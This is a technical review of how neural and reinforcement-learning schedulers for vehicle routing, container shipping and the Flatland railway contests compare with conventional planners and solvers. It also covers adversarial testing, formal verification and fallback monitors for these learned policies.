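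On the capacitated problem, nearest neighbour performed better than random insertion, which failed on 74 of the 110 instances and had an average gap of 75% on the rest.

| Method | Under 1,000 customers (99 instances) | 1,000 to 10,000 (5 instances) | Over 10,000 (6 instances) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 21.2% | 15.2% | 11.8% |
| LEHD | 11.3% (98 solved) | 19.2% | 32.8% (2 solved) |
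| ICAM | 5.0% | 11.7% | none solved |
| ELG | 8.0% | 18.5% | 29.4% (2 solved) |
| INViT | 13.2% | 19.0% | 23.9% (5 solved) |
| ReLD (RL) | 4.1% | 10.2% | 11.3% (3 solved) |
| L2R | 8.2% | 11.6% | 11.1% |

Nearest neighbour beat LEHD, ELG and INViT in both groups of larger instances, though those groups contain only 11 instances in total. L2R was the only one-pass network to solve every instance of both problems, and its average gap was below nearest neighbour's in every size group. L2R uses distance to narrow the stops it considers at each step.

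The older procedure made the networks look better mainly because its test maps resembled their training maps. It also compared networks trained separately for each map size with single networks used at every size, and it let some networks solve several transformed copies of each map while others had one attempt. The two procedures differ in maps, sizes and decoding, but L2C-Insert used greedy decoding in both, so its results are fairly comparable. On uniform maps of 10,000 cities, its gap was 7.8%, compared with 14.0% for random insertion. On public maps of 1,000 to 10,000 cities, its gap was 18.1%, compared with 15.3% for random insertion. The public maps were no larger, so the arrangement of the cities must have caused most of the increase in L2C-Insert's gap.

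Instance size doesn't explain every failure on the capacitated problem either. On instances with fewer than 1,000 customers, a supervised network called SIL had a gap of 21.4% after spending about 22 minutes improving each solution, while nearest neighbour had a gap of 21.2% after 0.03 seconds. The researchers tested five versions of SIL, trained on 1,000 to 100,000 customers, and used the best for their main results. The version trained on 1,000 customers did slightly worse, with a gap of 23.7%.

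Ba and colleagues attribute the failures to narrow training data rather than to a basic limit of neural networks. They did not retrain any networks, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

### Why some networks collapse and others don't

Askari and colleagues ran AM, POMO, LEHD and L2C-Insert on artificial maps with seven arrangements of stops, again with greedy decoding. The table shows each model's gap on the capacitated problem relative to solutions from hybrid genetic search (HGS), a solver built around a genetic algorithm.

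| Network | Training | 100 customers, uniform | 100 customers, clustered | 1,000 customers, uniform | 1,000 customers, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | RL | 7.7% | 12.9% | 63.9% | 303.4% |
| POMO | RL | 3.0% | 5.5% | 301.7% | 265.9% |
| LEHD | supervised | 4.2% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 10.8% |
| L2C-Insert | supervised | 3.9% | 5.0% | 5.4% | 10.8% |

A gap of 303% means that the vehicles drive about four times as far as necessary. AM and POMO both perform very poorly on large clustered maps. POMO's problem is size rather than clustering, because it does slightly worse on uniform maps of the same size. Its gap on uniform maps grew from 9.1% with 200 customers to 40.0% with 500. The gap was also 66.3% with only 20 customers, so smaller instances can be out of distribution too. AM also has trouble with size, but clustering makes its gap nearly five times as large.

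The TSP versions of all four networks were trained on uniform maps with 100 cities. For the capacitated problem, Askari and colleagues used the original developers' released networks and don't state the training size. On uniform maps, AM and POMO both had their smallest gaps at 100 customers, out of the six sizes tested. This suggests that they were trained on about 100 customers, which would make the largest test about ten times the training size.

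The researchers also found that, on TSP maps, POMO builds its trips by sweeping clockwise around the starting stop and AM by sweeping anticlockwise, while both swing repeatedly between the edge and the middle of the map. This works tolerably well on uniform maps but forces needless jumps between clusters on clustered ones. The swings become more pronounced as maps grow.

LEHD adapts its route to the map and seems to look a few stops ahead. A linear classifier trained on its decoder's activations could predict which stop LEHD would choose two steps later with about 80% accuracy, far higher than for AM or POMO. To test whether LEHD uses this information, Askari and colleagues took the route that would follow from its second-choice stop and strengthened the internal signals for the later stops on that route. LEHD's preference shifted towards the second choice, even though they hadn't altered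 the signals for either of its top two choices.

The researchers also tested whether the networks' results change when a map is rotated, which leaves all distances the same and so doesn't change nearest neighbour's trip, apart from ties. They rotated clustered TSP maps of 1,000 cities to six different angles and measured the difference between each network's best and worst gap. The difference averaged 114 percentage points for AM, 25 for POMO and about 3 for LEHD and L2C-Insert. However, L2C-Insert's difference averaged 92 points on one of the other map arrangements.

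The design of the decoder can't be the whole explanation for these failures, because retraining on clustered maps helped both POMO and LEHD.

| TSP maps | POMO, trained on uniform maps | POMO, trained on clustered maps | LEHD, trained on uniform maps | LEHD, trained on clustered maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cities, uniform | 0.9% | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 cities, uniform | 51.8% | 37.0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
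| 1,000 cities, clustered | 66.4% | 37.4% | 9.6% | 2.8% |

Clustered training also improved results on large uniform maps, but worsened them on small ones. This only partly supports the survey's explanation, because POMO's gap on large clustered maps was still more than 13 times LEHD's after both had trained on clusters. The rest of the difference could come from the decoder or from the training method. The experiment can't separate the two because LEHD wasn't trained with RL, which its developers considered impractical for such a large decoder because it would need too much memory.

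The survey's results suggest that RL training doesn't by itself cause poor performance outside the training distribution. ReLD was trained with RL and has a small decoder like POMO's, yet its gap was only 10.2% on the five capacitated instances with 1,000 to 10,000 customers. Its developers added distances between stops to the network's calculations and trained it on more varied instances.

### Search-based solvers with the same time

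LKH-3, the strongest TSP solver in the survey, starts with a complete trip and repeatedly exchanges several of its links for shorter ones. Ba and colleagues gave it a third of a second per city to bring its running time close to that of the slower networks. Its average gap on the 228 public TSP maps was 0.03%.

Of the networks, DRHG, a supervised network that repeatedly removes part of a trip and rebuilds it, came closest to LKH-3. On maps with fewer than 1,000 cities, DRHG took 770 seconds to find trips that were 0.10% longer than the best known, while LKH-3 matched the best known in 8 seconds. On maps with 1,000 to 10,000 cities, DRHG took about 48 minutes to reach a gap of 1.46%, and LKH-3 took about 11 minutes to reach 0.01%. DRHG was faster only on the largest maps, where it took 50 minutes and LKH-3 took four hours, but its gap there was 4.46% compared with 0.08% for LKH-3. The networks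 ran on a graphics card, so these times don't compare the methods on equal hardware.

On capacitated instances with fewer than 1,000 customers, HGS had a gap of 0.29% after 111 seconds. L2C-Insert, which can also keep improving its routes, had a gap of 3.21% after 344 seconds. With more than 10,000 customers, whether a neural solver wins depends on which conventional solver it is compared with. SIL had a gap of 7.4% after 71 minutes, slightly better than the 7.9% that HGS reached in 115 minutes, but AILS-II, a newer search-based solver, reached 1.6% in 94 minutes. Papers on neural routing rarely include AILS-II, so a network can appear to beat the best conventional methods on large instances when it has only beaten HGS.

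The survey has no comparison that gives the fast, one-pass networks and the heuristics equal running time. On maps with 1,000 to 10,000 cities, L2R needed about 16 seconds, and Ba and colleagues don't report what LKH-3 finds in that time. Random insertion took 0.05 seconds. A planner could run it about 300 times in different random orders while L2R builds one trip, but nobody tested whether the shortest of those 300 trips would be as short as L2R's.

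### Container barges and port trucks

Fleet operators must also handle orders that arrive while the vehicles are moving. *Optimizing inland container shipping through reinforcement learning* (Tomljenovic, Merzifonluoglu and Spigler, 2024) simulates nine container ships that serve 27 inland ports over a working week. Whenever a ship is idle in a port, the scheduler chooses its next port. The study models demand on five weeks of a company's records and tests nine scenarios, combining 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 containers at the start with three arrival rates for new orders.

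Under the strongest hand-written rule, a ship carrying a container due within ten hours sails to that container's port. Otherwise, it goes to the port where it can unload the most if it is more than 60% full, and to the nearest port with work to do if it is not. At most 1.8% of containers were late in any scenario under this rule. With a simpler rule that always serves the most urgent container, at most 0.5% were late, but ships spent 1.3 to 2 times as long travelling.

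An RL agent trained on all nine ships did badly, although the tests matched its training conditions most closely. Between 10% and 18% of containers were late, and its ships travelled at least 26% longer than under the three-step rule. The better agents were trained with a single ship and 500 containers, and each of the nine ships in the tests ran a copy of the same policy. One of these agents delivered everything on time, but its ships travelled about as much as under random decisions because its reward did not include travel. Tomljenovic and colleagues then trained it further with a penalty for travel, and the resulting agent kept travel low and delivered on time. They conclude that RL is robust and compares favourably with the rules when conditions are unpredictable.

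Going from one ship in training to nine in testing is a smaller change than it sounds. The tests began with 111 to 556 containers per ship, compared with 500 in training, and used the same ports and pattern of orders. Only 115 of the 702 possible routes appear in the company's records, and the simulator never generated orders on the others. The tests did add other ships, which affected one of the policy's inputs, the capacity already on its way to each port. With a single ship, that input must have been zero at every decision in training, so the agents coped with an input they had never learned to use. The tests didn't include new routes or closed ports, and they didn't compare the agents with a search-based solver.

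Jin, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Container port truck dispatching optimization using Real2Sim based deep reinforcement learning*, trained a network to assign the trucks that carry containers between a seaport's quay cranes and its storage yard. Many terminals tie a fixed group of trucks to each quay crane, which is easy to organise but leads to many empty journeys. The researchers built a detailed simulator from a large port's data, with variable driving and crane times, and designed the network to accept inputs of different lengths so it can handle different numbers of tasks.

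In the reported tests, the new method outperformed earlier ones and generalised much better across instances with different configurations. One benchmark was a strong hand-written rule that weighs supply and demand at each crane and had outperformed the methods in use at a terminal in Ningbo. Another was an earlier RL system that chooses between simple rules. The problems all derive from one port's data, so the tests varied the trucks' work but not the port. A terminal with a different layout would be a larger departure from training.

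## Public competitions on trains and deliveries

Researchers who propose a learned scheduler usually run the rival methods themselves and have little reason to tune them as carefully as their own network. In a public competition, each team tunes its own method, and the organisers run every entry on the same hidden problems with the same time limit. This makes weak baselines and unequal running times less of a problem. But the ranking depends on the organisers' scoring formula, and teams spend much of their effort on quirks of the contest software that no real operator would face.

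### The Flatland railway

Flatland is a simplified railway simulator from Swiss Federal Railways and AIcrowd, a platform that hosts programming contests. *Flatland-RL* (Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues, 2020) presents it as a fast way to try out new methods, RL in particular, for rescheduling trains after a disruption. The railway is a grid of cells, each with room for one train. At every time step, a train moves one cell along the track or stops, and at a switch it has at most two ways to go. Trains can't reverse in the contest, so if two enter a single-track stretch from opposite ends, both are stuck until the run ends and no other train can get through. Trains also break down at random for 20 to 50 steps.

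The 2020 contest attracted more than 700 participants. Laurent, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *Flatland Competition 2020*, set out its rules. On a map of w × h cells with n trains and c cities, a run lasts at most

t_max = ⌊8(w + h + n/c)⌋

steps. Apart from a tiny bonus when every train arrives, the score for the map is

score = 1 − Σ T_i / (n × t_max)

where T_i is the arrival time of train i, or t_max if it never arrives. For example, a 29 × 29 map with 18 trains and 3 cities has a limit of 8 × (58 + 6) = 512 steps. If the trains arrive at step 128 on average, the score is 0.75. If one train gets stuck and the other 17 still average 128, it falls to 0.71.

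An entry's total score was the sum of its scores on the maps it completed in 8 hours. The maps came in groups of ten, ranging from one train on 25 × 25 cells to 6,256 trains on 314 × 314. The run ended early if fewer than 25% of the trains in a group arrived. Teams therefore had to balance planning each map well against reaching more maps. *Scalable Rail Planning and Replanning with Soft Deadlines* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) says the organisers expected this format to disadvantage non-RL methods because they would be too slow on large maps.

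The test maps were secret, but the organisers published the program that generated them and the settings they used. A team could practise on as many similar maps as it had the computing resources to simulate. The contest therefore tested entries on unfamiliar track layouts and breakdowns, but these fell outside a network's training distribution only if its team had trained it on a narrower range of maps.

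### How the winning planner worked

*Scalable Rail Planning and Replanning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the winning entry, which builds a timetable with prioritised planning, a one-pass heuristic, and contains no neural network. The program ranks the trains, often with the shortest journeys first, and finds the fastest path for the top one. It then takes each remaining train in order and finds the fastest path that avoids the trains already planned.

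Suppose two trains are at opposite ends of a single track that takes 10 steps to cross. The planner sends the higher-ranked train first and makes the other wait, so they finish at about steps 10 and 20. If each train decided for itself and both set off, they would meet on the track and neither would arrive.

The first plan ignores breakdowns. When one happens, the program keeps the trains in their planned order at every cell, even if some have to wait. This guarantees that every train eventually arrives, though perhaps after the time limit. The basic entry had only these two parts, and the team then added four improvements.

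| Version | Maps solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised planning and fixed order after breakdowns | 349 | 282.6 |
| With a faster path search | 352 | 285.4 |
| With repeated re-planning of small groups of trains | not reported | 289.1 |
| With re-planning after breakdowns | not reported | 291.9 |
| With some trains planned only after others have left | 362 | 297.5 |

The faster path search treats consecutive free steps at a cell as one interval. If a cell is occupied only at step 40 of 100, the search considers two intervals instead of 99 separate steps.

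To improve the first plan, the program picks a few trains, such as a badly delayed one and those in its way, and plans new paths for them in random order. It keeps the new paths if total travel time falls. Li and colleagues used measurements from their own practice maps to set how many times the program repeats this process for each group of maps, so the planner was also tuned to the contest.

Re-planning after a breakdown removes unnecessary waits. Suppose trains 1, 2 and 3 are due at a junction in that order and train 1 breaks down for 20 steps. Train 2 has to wait because it would otherwise meet train 1 head-on. Under the fixed order, train 3 also waits, although it could safely go first. The program looks for trains that are waiting unnecessarily, like train 3, and gives them new paths.

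The last improvement, holding some trains back, started as a way to save computing time, but it also reduced traffic jams by keeping trains from forming closed loops. Trains in a closed loop can move only if all of them are working. Li and colleagues consider a loop of 50 trains. If each train breaks down once every 250 steps for an average of 35 steps, it works about 87.7% of the time, but all 50 work at once only about 0.14% of the time (0.877^50). The team tried to allow for future breakdowns when choosing paths, but gave up because trains rarely had another route around the congestion.

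### The best reinforcement-learning entry

The best RL entry, from a team called JBR_HSE, trained one network with PPO and ran a copy of it for every train. A train makes a decision only when it reaches a switch. Its input includes its own position and condition, a map of the track up to three branchings ahead, and messages from the trains it can see there. Each message is a list of numbers that the sender's copy of the network produces, and the network learned what to put in it during training. At each step, the reward is

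0.01 × (distance gained towards the destination) − 5 if deadlocked + 10 if arrived

A second network decides when trains may depart. The team trained it with supervised learning to estimate each train's chance of reaching its destination. At the start, only trains with a chance above 92% may leave, and the threshold falls over time.

Laurent and colleagues report these results for four of the entries:

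| Entry | Method | Score | Trains that arrived | Maps attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An_Old_Driver | planner | 297.5 | 98.6% | 363 |
| JBR_HSE | RL | 214.2 | 78.5% | 336 |
| Netcetera | RL | 181.5 | 88.1% | 229 |
| MARMot-Lab-NUS | RL | 127.9 | 66.4% | 230 |

JBR_HSE came eighth overall, behind seven entries that didn't use RL. The planner passed JBR_HSE's final score after 15 minutes. Netcetera ran out of time before reaching the most crowded maps, so its higher arrival rate doesn't mean that its network was better than JBR_HSE's.

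All three RL entries relied on hand-written rules. Netcetera built a graph of conflicting trains and gave priority to the train with the most conflicts. MARMot-Lab-NUS put traffic lights around each cluster of switches so that only one train could enter at a time, and called this the most effective part of its entry. It also capped the number of trains on the map. JBR_HSE learned its departure estimates, but people chose the threshold and how it decreased. The scores therefore reflect RL combined with rules, and a network without them would probably have done worse.

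### Why the planner won

The planner beat JBR_HSE by 83 points. Speed explains at most a third of that gap, because the planner attempted 27 more maps and each map is worth at most one point. The extra search wasn't decisive either, since the basic version of the planner already led by 68 points.

Central planning probably explains much more. Li and colleagues argue that a train can't foresee most deadlocks from its surroundings, because whether a track is safe depends on where distant trains will go. Even a network given the whole map would have to predict those paths, whereas the planner has already set them. JBR_HSE's experience fits this argument, since letting trains send each other messages helped more than any of its other changes to PPO.

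Complete Path Reservation, a much simpler planner from the 2019 contest, reserves a direction of travel on every cell of a train's path, so no later train can enter those cells in the opposite direction. Trains never deadlock, but many wait a long time. When Li and colleagues ran it on their own server, only 66% of trains arrived on maps with 1,006 trains, compared with 96% for their planner, but its total score was only 44 points lower. If that difference carried over to the official server, it would have scored about 253 and beaten every RL entry. A crude rule applied to the whole map therefore seems to work better than a learned policy that sees only part of it.

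Random choices may also have hurt some RL entries. In *Improving Sample Efficiency and Multi-Agent Communication in RL-based Train Rescheduling* (2020), Roost, Meier and colleagues describe their sixth-place entry in the 2019 contest, a network that brought 29.1% of trains to their destinations. They point out that if each of ten trains picks its best action 90% of the time, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) that at least one doesn't. A single poor move can block a line permanently, whereas in many video games it does little harm. Always taking the most probable action doesn't fully solve this, because in some situations the network rates several actions almost equally.

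It is harder to assess how the agents perform on maps larger than those they trained on. JBR_HSE said it had trained on relatively small maps and that performance might degrade on larger ones. The organisers ran all four entries for 90 hours without the usual stopping rules. Nearly all scores were very high on maps with few trains, but they began to fall at around 18 trains. However, crowded maps are harder for every method, and the planner's scores fell too. Separating the effect of crowding from the effect of training on small maps would have required a second network trained on large maps.

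### Has the gap narrowed?

The next contest, Flatland 3 in 2021, gave trains different speeds, departure times and target arrival times. It had 150 maps with 7 to 425 trains and a limit of 2 hours. A new version of the planner won with 135.5 points, and the best RL entry scored 27.9. Chen and colleagues report that the planner passed the RL score in 3 minutes, and that it scored 141.0 when the organisers re-ran it on a faster computer. The difference in points makes the RL entries look worse than they were on each map, because none got past the fourth group of ten maps, which had 50 trains each, and so none could have scored more than 40.

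A year later, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported in *Multi-Agent Path Finding via Tree LSTM* that a new RL scheduler scored 125.3, which would have put it third. They wrote a faster program for preparing the network's input, so the input for each train could cover more than ten branchings ahead instead of three, and they let the trains share this information. Only 66.4% of trains arrived under the new scheduler, compared with 88.0% for the winner and 76.9% for the entry with 118.0 points. The scoring formula penalises lateness, so an entry can score well even if many trains never arrive, provided the others are punctual.

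The new scheduler probably wouldn't have finished within the contest's time limit. The average times that Jiang and colleagues list for the 15 groups add up to 7,525 seconds, just over 2 hours. If those are averages per map, as they appear to be, all 150 maps would take about 21 hours. At that speed, the scheduler would have completed 93 maps in 2 hours and scored about 82.

The paper also includes the comparison missing in 2020. Jiang and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of trains and tested them on the same map sizes. The table shows the share of trains that arrived, averaged over five map sizes for 80 trains.

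| Trains in training | Maps with 50 trains | Maps with 80 trains |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 86% | 51% |
| 80 | not reported | 67% |
| 200 | 56% | 54% |

On maps with 80 trains, the network trained with 50 did 16 percentage points worse than the one trained with 80. Results varied widely from map to map, but the difference went in the same direction at all five sizes. The researchers made the networks for more trains by training the 50-train network further, so the 80-train network also had more training. But extra training alone can't explain the pattern, because the 200-train network had even more and did 30 points worse than the 50-train network on maps with 50 trains. The score of 125.3 required four networks for different numbers of trains, whereas the planner needs no retraining for a new size.

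In *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) report that a learned scheduler beats the 2020 winner's method on crowded maps. One network decides when each train departs and another chooses its route. Both learned by imitating a tree search, which tries out many sequences of moves in the simulator, so this is not RL in the usual trial-and-error sense. On the largest maps tested, with 80 trains, about half the trains arrived and at most 5% were deadlocked. The researchers ran all the methods themselves.

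The planner's poor result in that comparison is surprising. Castagna and colleagues report that it suffered from deadlocks and attribute its weaker performance to running all trains at one speed, when the original version was designed for several. But all trains also had the same speed in the 2020 contest, where the planner brought every train to its destination on all 400 first-round maps, 140 of which had 80 trains. The 2026 maps had fewer tracks in each city, which makes congestion worse, but fixing the order of trains after breakdowns should still have prevented deadlocks, so the researchers may have run prioritised planning without that step. The gap has clearly narrowed since 2021, but there is no good evidence that a learned scheduler has overtaken the full planner under contest conditions.

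### Imitating delivery drivers

In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a contest to predict the order in which delivery drivers would visit their stops. Experienced drivers often depart from the shortest route because they know about parking, traffic or how the van is loaded. The organisers released thousands of past routes and scored entrants' predictions for other routes by how closely they matched what a good driver had done.

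The winners, Cook, Held and Helsgaun, describe their method in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021). Their program turns patterns in the past routes into constraints and penalizes a route for each violation. For example, drivers usually finished one small zone before entering the next. The program then improves the route by exchanging links between stops, as the LKH-3 solver does. It accepts an exchange that lowers the penalty even if the route gets longer, and it prefers the shorter of two routes with equal penalties.

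Suppose a van has two stops in zone A and two in zone B. A route that visits A, B, A and B may be slightly shorter than one that finishes A first, but the van has to return to zones it has already left. The program would choose the longer route because drivers usually finish one zone before starting another.

This entry learns constraints from records and leaves the rest to a conventional search. The result shows that a solver can incorporate drivers' habits without a neural network. It provides little evidence about RL, because an RL agent trained to minimise distance would have been pursuing the wrong objective. The test routes also came from the same cities as the training routes, so the contest didn't test whether the learned constraints would suit a new city.

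### Learning inside an optimiser

The EURO Meets NeurIPS competition of 2022 brought together researchers from operations research and machine learning. In the static part, entrants planned routes for vehicles of limited capacity to customers who each had to be served within a time window. In the dynamic part, new requests arrived during the day, and the entrants' programs repeatedly chose which to send out immediately and which to hold. Holding a request may let a van serve it together with a later one nearby, but if the program waits too long, the van misses the customer's time window.

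The winning team, Kléopatra, used a neural network only to give each waiting request a prize, an estimate of the value of serving it now. A version of hybrid genetic search then chooses the requests and routes with the largest total of prizes minus travel distance. For example, if a request adds 4 km to a route, the solver includes it if its prize is 6 but leaves it for later if its prize is 3, unless the van must leave now to meet the request's time window.

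The solver enforces capacities and time windows itself, so a bad prize can lead to an inefficient route but can't overload a van. The network learned by imitating the decisions that would have been best if all the day's requests had been known in advance. The result is good evidence for putting learning inside a solver, but it doesn't show that RL is the best way to train the network. The organisers also generated the test days in much the same way as the practice days, so it's unclear how well the prizes would work if the pattern of orders changed.

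## Tests designed to make learned schedulers fail, and fallbacks

Benchmarks and competitions mostly measure how a scheduler does on typical problems. Some researchers instead search for problems on which a particular network does badly, or try to prove that it never makes a certain mistake. Others accept that a network will sometimes fail and build a monitor that switches to a simple policy when it does.

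### Sampling test cases and searching for bad ones

Suppose a depot stands on a straight road, with customers 3 and 11 km to the east and 6 km to the west. Under the nearest neighbour rule, a van drives 34 km, which is the shortest possible trip. A tester then adds one customer somewhere between the outermost two. The shortest trip is still 34 km, because the van already has to pass every point on that stretch. If the tester picks the position at random, the rule's trip grows by 0.8 km on average. If the tester tries every position, they find that a customer 4 km to the west adds 6 km, or 18%, because the van turns back after its first stop in the east, serves both western customers and then has to cross the whole stretch to reach the last customer in the east.

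Random sampling estimates average performance, but it easily misses rare failures. If one problem in 10,000 makes a scheduler fail, 1,000 random tests have a 90% chance of missing it. Searching for failures finds such problems much faster, but doesn't show how often they would occur in use.

### Reordering the same jobs

Listing the same jobs in a different order doesn't change a scheduling problem or its shortest makespan. Schmidl, Simão and Jansen (2024), in *A Supervised Learning Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning for Job Shop Scheduling*, tested whether it changes the schedules a network produces. They trained a separate network for 30 minutes on each of ten Taillard job shops, each with 30 jobs and 20 machines. The network's input is a row of 210 numbers, seven for each job. When two jobs swap places, their numbers enter the network at different positions, so different weights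 apply to them.

With the jobs in their original order, the ten networks had an average makespan of 2,473. Moving 6 of the 30 jobs raised it 12%, to 2,767, and reordering the whole list raised it to 2,805. Moving six jobs was therefore enough to cause nearly all of the increase, although Schmidl and colleagues describe performance as deteriorating with the amount of disorder. The networks averaged 2,787 on the nine job shops they hadn't trained on. A network therefore did no better on its own job shop in a new order than on an unfamiliar one, which suggests that it had memorised a sequence of decisions.

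Each result for reordered jobs is an average over 100 random orders. The researchers chose a change they expected to cause trouble, but they didn't search for the worst order, which would have given even longer schedules.

The researchers then tried to make the networks more robust through imitation. Each trained network labelled situations from its own job shop with the action it would take. The researchers shuffled the jobs in these examples to varying degrees and trained new networks to copy the labels. They also tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. All the networks trained on shuffled examples had a higher average makespan across the ten job shops than the original networks, by 1.7% to 6.0%. Training on unshuffled examples without dropout gave the best result, lowering the average makespan by only 0.4% and its variation from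 case to case by 15%. When the researchers left out one job shop they considered an outlier, light shuffling also lowered the average makespan by about 0.4%.

These tests don't show whether imitation removes the sensitivity to job order, because the researchers appear to have run the new networks on the ten job shops only in their original order. A more direct fix is to score each waiting job with the same small network, as RLScheduler does, so that a job's score doesn't depend on its place in the list. Graph networks such as L2D's have a similar property. Dispatching rules do too, since a new order can change only how they break ties.

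### Altered instances with a known optimum

Measuring how badly a solver does on an altered problem requires knowing that problem's best solution, which can take hours to find. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues avoid this search in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) by making only changes whose effect on the best solution they can calculate.

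For the travelling salesman problem, they start from a map with a known shortest trip and add a stop Z. If the van visits Z between stops A and B, the detour is

d(A, B) = c(A, Z) + c(Z, B) − c(A, B)

Suppose P and Q are neighbours on the shortest trip, and inserting a new stop Z between them lengthens the trip less than inserting it between any other pair of stops would. Then inserting Z between P and Q gives the new shortest trip. This is because removing Z from any trip that includes it leaves a trip through the old stops, which is at least as long as the old shortest trip, and putting Z back adds at least as much length as inserting it between P and Q.

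For example, four stops at the corners of an 8 km by 6 km rectangle have a shortest round trip of 28 km. A fifth stop lies outside the rectangle, 3 km from the middle of a long side and 5 km from each end of it. Inserting the stop between those two corners adds 5 + 5 − 8 = 2 km, while inserting it between any other pair would add at least 4.8 km. The new shortest round trip is therefore 30 km, which we can work out without running a solver.

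The attack uses the network's own parameters to calculate which way to move each added stop so that the network's error increases, then moves the stop slightly and repeats. If a stop breaks the detour condition, the program tries to push it back, and at the end it discards any stops that still break the condition. Adding five stops to 20-stop maps raised the gap of a network called ConvTSP above 2%. This is a mild failure, since farthest insertion, a simple rule, has a gap of 2.3% on ordinary maps.

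The same researchers had more dramatic results with satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of logical conditions. Each condition is a clause such as "x or not y", whose literals are "x" and "not y". If the tester knows values that satisfy every clause, they can add or delete literals and the problem will still have a solution, as long as each clause keeps a literal that those values make true. The table shows how often a network called NeuroSAT correctly judged whether a solution exists. Half the problems have one, so guessing would score 50%.

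| Test problems | 10–40 variables | 10–40 variables, after adversarial training | 50–100 variables | 50–100 variables, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.1% | 89.6% | 81.1% | 82.7% |
| Random changes | 86.4% | 87.3% | 78.6% | 80.8% |
| Searched changes | 50.0% | 54.0% | 39.4% | 44.4% |

Random changes to the problems lowered NeuroSAT's accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, while changes of the same size found by searching for failures lowered it by about 40. A tester who tried only random changes would have called the network robust. Altering 0.2% of the literals in solvable problems caused it to misjudge more than half of those problems.

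Adversarial training, which trains the network further on some of the altered problems, slightly improved results on unaltered problems. It recovered only 4 to 5 points under attack, so most of the weakness remained. Geisler and colleagues show that a network could in principle be both accurate and robust, because every altered problem still has a definite right answer. They suspect that NeuroSAT isn't expressive enough.

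All the networks in this study learned from solved examples rather than by RL. The attack doesn't depend on how a network was trained, so it would also work on an RL scheduler whose output changes smoothly with its input, but the effect could be much larger or smaller.

### Proving properties of a scheduler

A search that finds no failures may have missed one. Formal verification can rule out failures within a range of inputs by checking the whole range at once. The tester states a property, and the verifier either proves it or returns an input that violates it.

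A toy scheduler shows how this works. Its only input is u, the share of the cluster in use. It scores waiting at 1 and starting a job at 2 − max(0, 4u − 2), then takes the action with the higher score. The property to verify is that the scheduler waits whenever u is at least 0.8. In that range 4u − 2 is positive, so starting a job scores 4 − 4u. This is at most 0.8, which is below the score for waiting, so the property holds for every value in the range. If the tester extends the range down to u = 0.7, the verifier returns u = 0.7 as a counterexample, because starting a job scores 1.2 there.

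Many neural networks combine weighted sums with this max(0, x) function. Each use of the function splits the verification problem into two cases, one where the result is zero and one where it is x. With n uses, there are up to 2^n combinations of cases, so verifiers rely on methods that rule out many combinations at once.

In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) built the verification tool whiRL and applied it to DeepRM, the scheduler that represents a cluster as an image. Their version had 10 processors, 10 units of memory and five job slots. A small job needed one processor and one unit of memory for one time step, while a large job needed the entire cluster for 20 steps.

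| Cluster | Waiting jobs | Required behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Five small | Does not prefer waiting | Held |
| Full | Five small | Prefers waiting | Failed |
| Full | Five large | Prefers waiting | Failed |

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) explains the two failures using an improved version of the tool. Within a few seconds, the tool proved that when all five slots hold identical jobs, the network always rates starting job 2 above waiting, however full the cluster is. The two failures were therefore the network's normal behaviour. The network also passed the first test for the wrong reason, because it would have rated starting a job above waiting even if the cluster had been full.

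This proof covers one trained network, and another DeepRM network might behave differently. It also doesn't show how often a full cluster has five identical jobs waiting. An operator could use action masking to block impossible choices, but the network's preference still wouldn't depend on the state of the cluster.

Verifiers can only handle networks up to a certain size, which Eliyahu and colleagues put at tens of thousands of neurons for a single decision. To check a property over t consecutive decisions, the verifier has to analyse t linked copies of the network, so the worst-case effort rises from 2^n to 2^(tn) for a network of n neurons. Amir and colleagues proved two properties of Aurora, a network with one hidden layer of 48 neurons that controls how fast a computer sends data. Proving that Aurora eventually speeds up when the connection stays excellent required two copies of the network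 and took a few seconds. Proving that it eventually slows down when the connection stays poor required five copies and took about four and a half hours.

Decima could be impractical to verify on a busy cluster, even though its parameter count looks small enough. It applies its networks again for every stage of every job, and a verifier would probably have to treat each use as another copy.

Many properties that researchers have checked also cover only a small part of the input range. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, compare two runs of the same policy π, one on a state x and one on a slightly different state x + s, and require

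f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

for every x in the operating range and every permitted change s. If f measures the size of the difference between the two actions, the property says that small measurement errors can't cause large changes in behaviour. With another choice of f, it says that the action moves in the right direction, for example that an autoscaler never removes replicas because processor use went up. The same form can compare a learned policy with a trusted baseline and look for states in which they act very differently. The researchers tested this approach on video streaming, wireless networks and data transmission, and it found failures that checks at individual points would easily miss. They didn't test it on job scheduling.

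A verifier can also guide training. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) introduces Reintrainer, a method that changes the reward according to how far the network's action breaks a stated property and uses a verifier to check progress. On six standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, four of seven networks trained in the usual way violated their properties. All seven trained with Reintrainer satisfied them and earned at least as much reward. These tasks are much simpler than factory scheduling, and an engineer still has to think of the right properties in advance.

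### Switching to a simple policy

A learned policy that fails in some situations may still be useful if a program can recognise those situations in time to switch to a fallback. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) tested this idea on video streaming, where a video player chooses the picture quality of each few-second segment. The learned policy was Pensieve, and the fallback was a simple rule called Buffer-Based.

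They compared three warning signals:

- Novelty detection compares recent download speeds with those in the training data.
- An agent ensemble consists of five policies trained from different random starting points. The signal is how much they disagree about what to do.
- A value ensemble consists of five networks that predict future reward under Pensieve's policy. The signal is how much their predictions differ.

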